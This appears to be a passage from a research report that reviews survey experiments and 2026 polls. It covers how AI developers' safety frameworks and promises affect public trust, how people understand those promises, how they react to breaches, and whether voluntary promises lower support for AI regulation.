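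Survey experiments can also underestimate how much safety statements change what people believe. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2012) examines how messages that people met before an experiment affect its results. By 2026, people had had several years to hear AI companies describe their caution. If those messages had already raised trust, both groups would start with that higher trust, and the experiment would measure only what one more statement adds. It might find no effect because the earlier statements had worked. Inventing a company like Larch doesn't fully solve this, because people will judge it by what they already think of AI companies.

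Researchers can design experiments that better show how safety statements affect people outside a study. They can interview people again after a month to see whether the effect lasts, or show them a critic's reply beside the statement, as a news story might. They can offer the statement as one of several links and record who clicks on it, which measures whether people notice it as well as whether it persuades them. They could also send a random group real safety news every week for a year. But none of these designs could show what the public would now believe if developers had never published safety statements, because no comparable public has gone without them.

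## What have experiments found about safety statements, understanding and trust?

No published experiment seems to have shown people a real AI developer's safety commitment, or a documented breach of one, and compared their beliefs with those of people who saw something else. Nobody has tried the four-group test of Larch's promise on real commitments such as Anthropic's pledge to pause or xAI's limit on lying. Researchers have instead studied invented AI companies, labels on AI products, news about AI, and promises by companies in other industries. The less the material in an experiment resembles a real safety framework, the less reliably its numbers predict how people would respond to one, although the direction of an effect may still be the same.

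*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports one of the experiments closest to this question, a small one about a future company whose AI model has experiences of its own. Members of the public rated the company's project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average rating was 0.25 when the company had safeguards, −0.70 when it had none, and 0.04 in the control group. Compared with the control group, support was 0.74 points lower without safeguards but only 0.21 points higher with them.

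The gain may not be real. Each group had about 250 people. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which would be ordinary on such a scale, the 95% margin of error for each difference would be

1.96 × 1.2 × √(1 ÷ 250 + 1 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.21

Chance could just about explain the gain from announcing safeguards, but the loss from having none is far too large for that. Perhaps people assume that a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise, so announcing them adds little. If people think about real developers in the same way, a new safety framework would do little for a developer's reputation, but news that the developer had no safeguards would damage it.

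The experiment used only one imaginary company, which limits the conclusions it can support. It presented the safeguards as fact, so participants didn't have to decide whether to believe the company. It also measured support for a project, which isn't the same as trust in the company. Because the model in the story could have experiences, some participants may have been thinking more about protecting the model than about protecting themselves.

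### What makes people trust an AI company?

The most detailed evidence comes from Singapore. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, described invented companies by five features, each with three versions, giving 243 possible descriptions. In February 2024, 600 people from Telegram groups for research volunteers each graded 40 descriptions. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice, without telling the participants, and analysed the remaining 16,200.

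The table shows how much each version raised a company's grade compared with the version in the second column.

| Feature | Starting point | Middle version | Version meant to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its AI works | No explanations | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Attitude to society | Sees no social benefits and ignores customer feedback | Sees benefits but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Sees benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
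| Standards it follows | Its own internal standards | National industry standards: +0.47 | International industry standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Performance | Copes with standard environments | And with certain complex ones: +0.12 | And with a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

Prissé and colleagues do not state the range of the grades, so it is hard to say whether 1.82 is a large effect in absolute terms. A company with the starting version of every feature received a grade of about 2.9. Moving from internal to international standards raised the grade about a third as much as moving from no explanations to full ones.

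The row on standards matters most for safety frameworks, because companies write those themselves. People trusted companies that followed internal standards less than companies that followed someone else's. But every company in the experiment followed standards of some kind, so the results can't show whether a company with its own rules earns more trust than one with none, which a developer deciding whether to publish a framework would want to know. Every description also said that the company "adheres to" its standards, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company breaks them.

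A second task suggests that internal standards can count against a company more than the table implies. Participants made 20 choices between two companies, each with the middle version of every feature but one. When both companies had a bad feature, people chose the one with internal standards just 40% of the time, barely more often than the one that explained nothing (37%). When these two were paired with each other, people chose them almost equally often.

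The grades suggest a different result, since dropping from selective explanations to none lowers the grade by 0.87 points, while dropping from national standards to internal ones lowers it by 0.47. People apparently mind internal standards much less when they appear in a list of five features than when they stand out. A newspaper story about a developer that judges itself by its own rules is probably more like the second task than the first.

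The preference for outside standards over internal ones appeared in both tasks and in the practice rounds. The preference for international over national standards is less certain, because national standards did slightly better in the practice rounds (+0.52 against +0.40).

The results may also differ elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gathers surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia consistently trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A national standard may therefore help a company in Singapore more than one in California. The participants were also fairly young (32 on average), and two thirds had a tertiary education.

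### Can a reassuring word do the work?

Developers give their safety frameworks reassuring titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An experiment on driving assistants gives some idea of how much effect such wording has.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, randomly assigned 478 people to read guidelines, attributed to experts, for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Everyone then read three scenarios in which AI helped someone plan a journey, park or steer. The two groups' scenarios differed only in whether they used "trustworthy" or "reliable" and related words. After each scenario, people said how accountable and blameworthy the AI was, and how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it.

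The word made no detectable difference to any of these four judgements. The largest gap between the groups was 0.08 on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals exclude gaps of more than about 0.2, so any effect on the scenarios was small.

Dorsch and Deroy also asked eight general questions about accepting the technology. People in the "trustworthy" group rated the AI as easier to use and more benevolent. The researchers had predicted the opposite for benevolence and made no prediction about ease of use. They tested 13 outcomes in all. If the tests were independent and the label had no effect, the chance of at least two false positives at the usual 5% level would be about 14%, so the finding on benevolence needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

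Every participant in the study saw one of the two labels. Both words may have raised trust by the same amount, but the study had no unlabelled group to test this. The words also did not come from a carmaker trying to sell a product. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that the word "responsible" in a policy's title would change how people judge a particular incident.

### Does news about AI make people trust it?

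*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,491 people from a panel that represents American adults. In spring 2024, each person read three short news items, on language, medicine and romance. A random half read about AI in each field, and the other half read about scientific advances that didn't involve AI. After each item, people said how much they trusted the advance "based on the information provided".

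| Field | AI item | Other item | Trust in the AI item, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 standard deviations lower |
| Language | The abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 lower |
| Romance | Relationships with chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of love | 1.22 lower |

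The study's title is slightly stronger than its design supports. The results show that people trusted the study's AI items less than its other items. They don't show whether learning about AI raised or lowered trust in it, because nobody rated their trust in AI without reading something first.

The items also differed in ways other than the presence of AI. A chatbot companion is a product people might use, while the brain chemistry of love is a finding about how people already are, so someone could distrust the first more without being especially suspicious of AI. The two medical items, which both describe a new tool against cancer, are the best matched and produced by far the smallest gap. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that closer matches in the other two fields would have shrunk their gaps as well.

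The useful result for safety statements is how much trust varied with the way the technology is used. People might respond quite differently to a developer's promise about medical advice than to the same developer's promise about AI companions, even if the wording were the same. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include any company promises.

### Do people understand what a company has promised?

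Hardly any of this research tests whether people understood what they read. The few clues are not encouraging.

Prissé and colleagues meant the phrase "a limited amount of data it has designed specifically for this task" to describe the best training data a company could have. But participants marked companies down by 0.22 points for this feature in the practice rounds, and chose the company with it only 17% of the time in the direct comparisons. The researchers suspect that people did not realise the phrase described high-quality data.

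Many phrases in safety reports could fail in the same way. For example, Larch might write that it tested a version of the model without refusals. This is usually a tougher test of what the model can do, and Larch may expect it to reassure people. But someone new to the subject might learn only that Larch has built an AI that never refuses a request.

In the same experiment, participants saw only a sentence saying that the company provided an explanation, not the explanation itself, yet that sentence raised the grade more than anything else did. Prissé and colleagues conclude that explaining the technology publicly gives people confidence even if they might not understand the explanation. They suggest that participants may expect society to evaluate the technology and tell them whether to trust it.

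It is sensible to rely on others to read a document if somebody competent does read it. Few people check a bridge's engineering drawings, but it is reassuring that inspectors can. The trust would not be warranted if it stayed the same whatever the document contained. The experiment did not vary the content, so it is possible that a long but empty system card would gain a developer as much trust as a long, informative one.

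Nikolova and Angrisani asked people whether they had a good understanding of each advance. Differences in their answers accounted for 0.05 of the 0.75 gap in trust for language, and for almost none of the gap in medicine. Excitement mattered far more in medicine, and fear more in language. These figures are only suggestive, because the experiment did not manipulate understanding, fear or excitement, and people who trust an advance may be more willing to say they understand it.

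The best-known evidence that people misread companies' promises comes from research on online privacy notices. Kirsten Martin, a scholar of technology ethics, ran two vignette studies in which people judged whether online tracking practices complied with a website's notice. Participants thought the notice offered more protection than it did. They seemed to read their own expectations into it, and so saw practices they disliked as breaches even when the notice allowed them.

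Like privacy notices, safety frameworks are long documents that companies write and most people have not read, even if they know the documents exist. People might wrongly assume that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the advice ChatGPT gives to teenagers.

People see a privacy notice whenever they sign up for something, and they have firm views about what a website should do with their data, but few have any view about what a company should do when a model can break into a network. With fewer expectations to project, they might misread a safety framework less than a privacy notice, or misread it in a different direction. The parallel between the two is a good reason to test how people read safety frameworks, but it supports little beyond that.

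People also differ over what a promise about the future means for the present. *Impact of Corporate Commitments on Public Attitudes* (Anderson and Lenton, 2019) analysed comments on companies' pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens. Some commenters criticised the timeline, and some doubted that the companies would follow through. Others were complacent, and the researchers grouped their comments under the heading "Everything is fine now". That reaction is a misunderstanding if the deadline is years away. An analysis of comments can't show how common each reaction would be among the public, or whether the pledge caused it.

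### How do people react to a broken promise?

Marketing researchers have tested how people react when a company's conduct contradicts its statements about social responsibility. People see more hypocrisy when the statement comes before the bad behaviour than when it comes after. There is also evidence that companies with more credibility are more vulnerable to damage from such contradictions.

AI developers nearly always publish a framework before the releases it governs, which puts them in the worse position. If these results apply to them, breaking a framework would damage a developer's reputation more than behaving the same way and announcing a policy afterwards. Anthropic, which got the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, would also have more to lose from a proven breach than xAI. This assumes that people hear about the breach.

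In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs distinguish between people seeing a company as hypocritical because of deceptive practices and seeing it that way because its behaviour is merely inconsistent.

The disputes over AI releases include allegations of both open inconsistency and deception. xAI appears to have been openly inconsistent, since it published the score that exceeded its own limit on lying, while California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its control of dangerous tests. An experiment that described every breach in the same words would miss this difference, which may be most of what people care about.

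People don't judge all false claims equally harshly, either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, ran an experiment with 401 people on companies that falsely claimed to use AI or falsely denied using it. False denials drew harsher moral judgements than honest statements that a company used no AI, but false claims of using AI had no such effect. A feeling of betrayal appeared to explain the difference.

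A false safety claim could resemble either of these. If Larch reports 200 hours of testing after doing 90, it has boasted, and on this evidence it might not lose customers' trust. But the false figure also hides a danger from customers, much as the denials hid the AI, so they could feel betrayed. No experiment has tested which of these opposite results occurs.

### Do voluntary promises weaken the demand for laws?

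A safety statement could persuade people that a law is unnecessary, even if it leaves their trust unchanged. The main evidence for this comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, who often call for environmental laws.

The experiments covered six issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. In the procedure Malhotra (2019) describes, people first said how strongly they supported the government's rule. They then read about a voluntary programme that was either deep, with 70% recycled content in plastic containers, or shallow, with 30%. Either all the companies in the industry had joined it or only half had. Then people said again how strongly they supported the rule.

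In all three groups, relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation. Malhotra reports the size of this effect using simulations of how often the pro-regulation side would win.

| Voluntary programme | Simulated cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Shallow, all companies | 16% |
| Deep, all companies | 4% |

Programmes with half the companies reduced the figure only slightly. When every company took part, the shallow programme reduced it by 52 points, about four fifths of the 64-point fall under the deep one. Malhotra concludes that industry-wide greenwashing may be effective, because people pay more attention to how many companies take part than to what they do.

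These percentages are not the shares of people who changed their minds, and stating support in a survey is different from voting. Asking the same question twice could also have led people to change their answers or stick to them. But that would not easily explain why a programme with all the companies had a much larger effect than one with half of them, which is the comparison that matters here.

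In the 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues, a programme lowered the demand for a law "only when nearly all companies" in an industry had joined. The published article reports that the effects were strongest when all of them joined, so a programme without the whole industry may still lower the demand somewhat.

On this evidence, a joint pledge by AI companies would do more to hold off legislation than a strict framework from one developer. An industry-wide promise of "appropriate testing" might affect the debate a good deal, even if a promise of 200 hours of testing from Larch alone hardly did. The Seoul commitments come fairly close to such a joint pledge, although DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed them by summer 2026.

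AI might also differ from packaging. Half the companies using recycled plastic brings roughly half the benefit, but if one AI company out of twenty ignores the rules and its model causes a disaster, it may matter little that the other nineteen were careful. People who recognize this might reject any voluntary scheme as a substitute for a law, or they might be impressed by a long list of signatories, as they were with plastic.

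### When a company's example helps the law

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two experiments that an announced change in corporate practice can raise support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views. They looked at politically contested practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They set out two rival predictions, that public support for a law might fall after companies act because the problem seems to be under control, or that it might rise because the companies' action draws attention to a problem that needs a law.

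The two studies may be more compatible than they appear. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws far stricter than the voluntary programme, such as a ban on packaging that companies had offered only to recycle. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what the companies had already adopted. A company's action could plausibly make the stricter law look excessive and the matching law look reasonable, since it shows that companies can afford the practice.

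If the same holds for AI, voluntary commitments might help some kinds of regulation and hinder others. Published safety frameworks might have made it easier to pass a law like California's SB 53, which made such frameworks compulsory, but they might make it harder to pass a law that required a licence or banned some kinds of development. No experiment has tested this with AI laws, and political views could complicate the effect, as they did in Dana and Nadler's study.

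The closest experiment on AI tested messages about its environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. This is consistent with the worry that good news about a technology weakens demand for rules. Safety commitments may have a different effect, however, because they are promises about conduct, and a safety framework has to describe the disasters it is meant to prevent.

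Two other studies link trust in companies to views on regulation, but neither shows that one causes the other. One of them, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. Liking AI for other reasons could explain both answers.

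In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between ways of governing AI whose features varied at random. People preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, though those with more confidence in technology companies did so only slightly. So a safety statement that raised trust in developers would not necessarily turn people against regulation. But the experiment did not randomise people's confidence, so it can't show how their preferences would change if that confidence rose.

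### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Polls taken in 2026 found that the public doesn't want to leave safety to AI companies, but these polls can't show whether any developer's statement affected that view.

The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), by the advocacy group AIPI, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Advocacy groups choose their questions with a purpose, but polls by other organisations found similar results.

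*Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June. 43% thought the rules AI companies propose would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. Twice as many people trusted the government to judge a model's safety as trusted Anthropic, a result Verasight reported while the two were in dispute over a new model. Respondents chose between the two, so someone who trusted neither could still have picked the government.

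Just Capital (2026), a non-profit research group, asked 1,000 adults on 18 August who should oversee AI. Overall, 18% chose a coalition of companies, compared with 29% of people who use AI every day. Using AI may make people more relaxed about the companies, or people who are already relaxed about them may use it more.

Pollsters don't always mean the same thing by trust. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures it by asking how much people trust each AI brand to do the right thing. A respondent might answer with privacy, prices or jobs in mind.

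The most relevant question comes from a Just Capital poll, which asked people to predict their own reactions. Just over half said that a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI companies, including some who opposed a pause. OpenAI published its account of its first training pause on the day of the poll, so a before-and-after study with a control group could have tested this prediction almost immediately.
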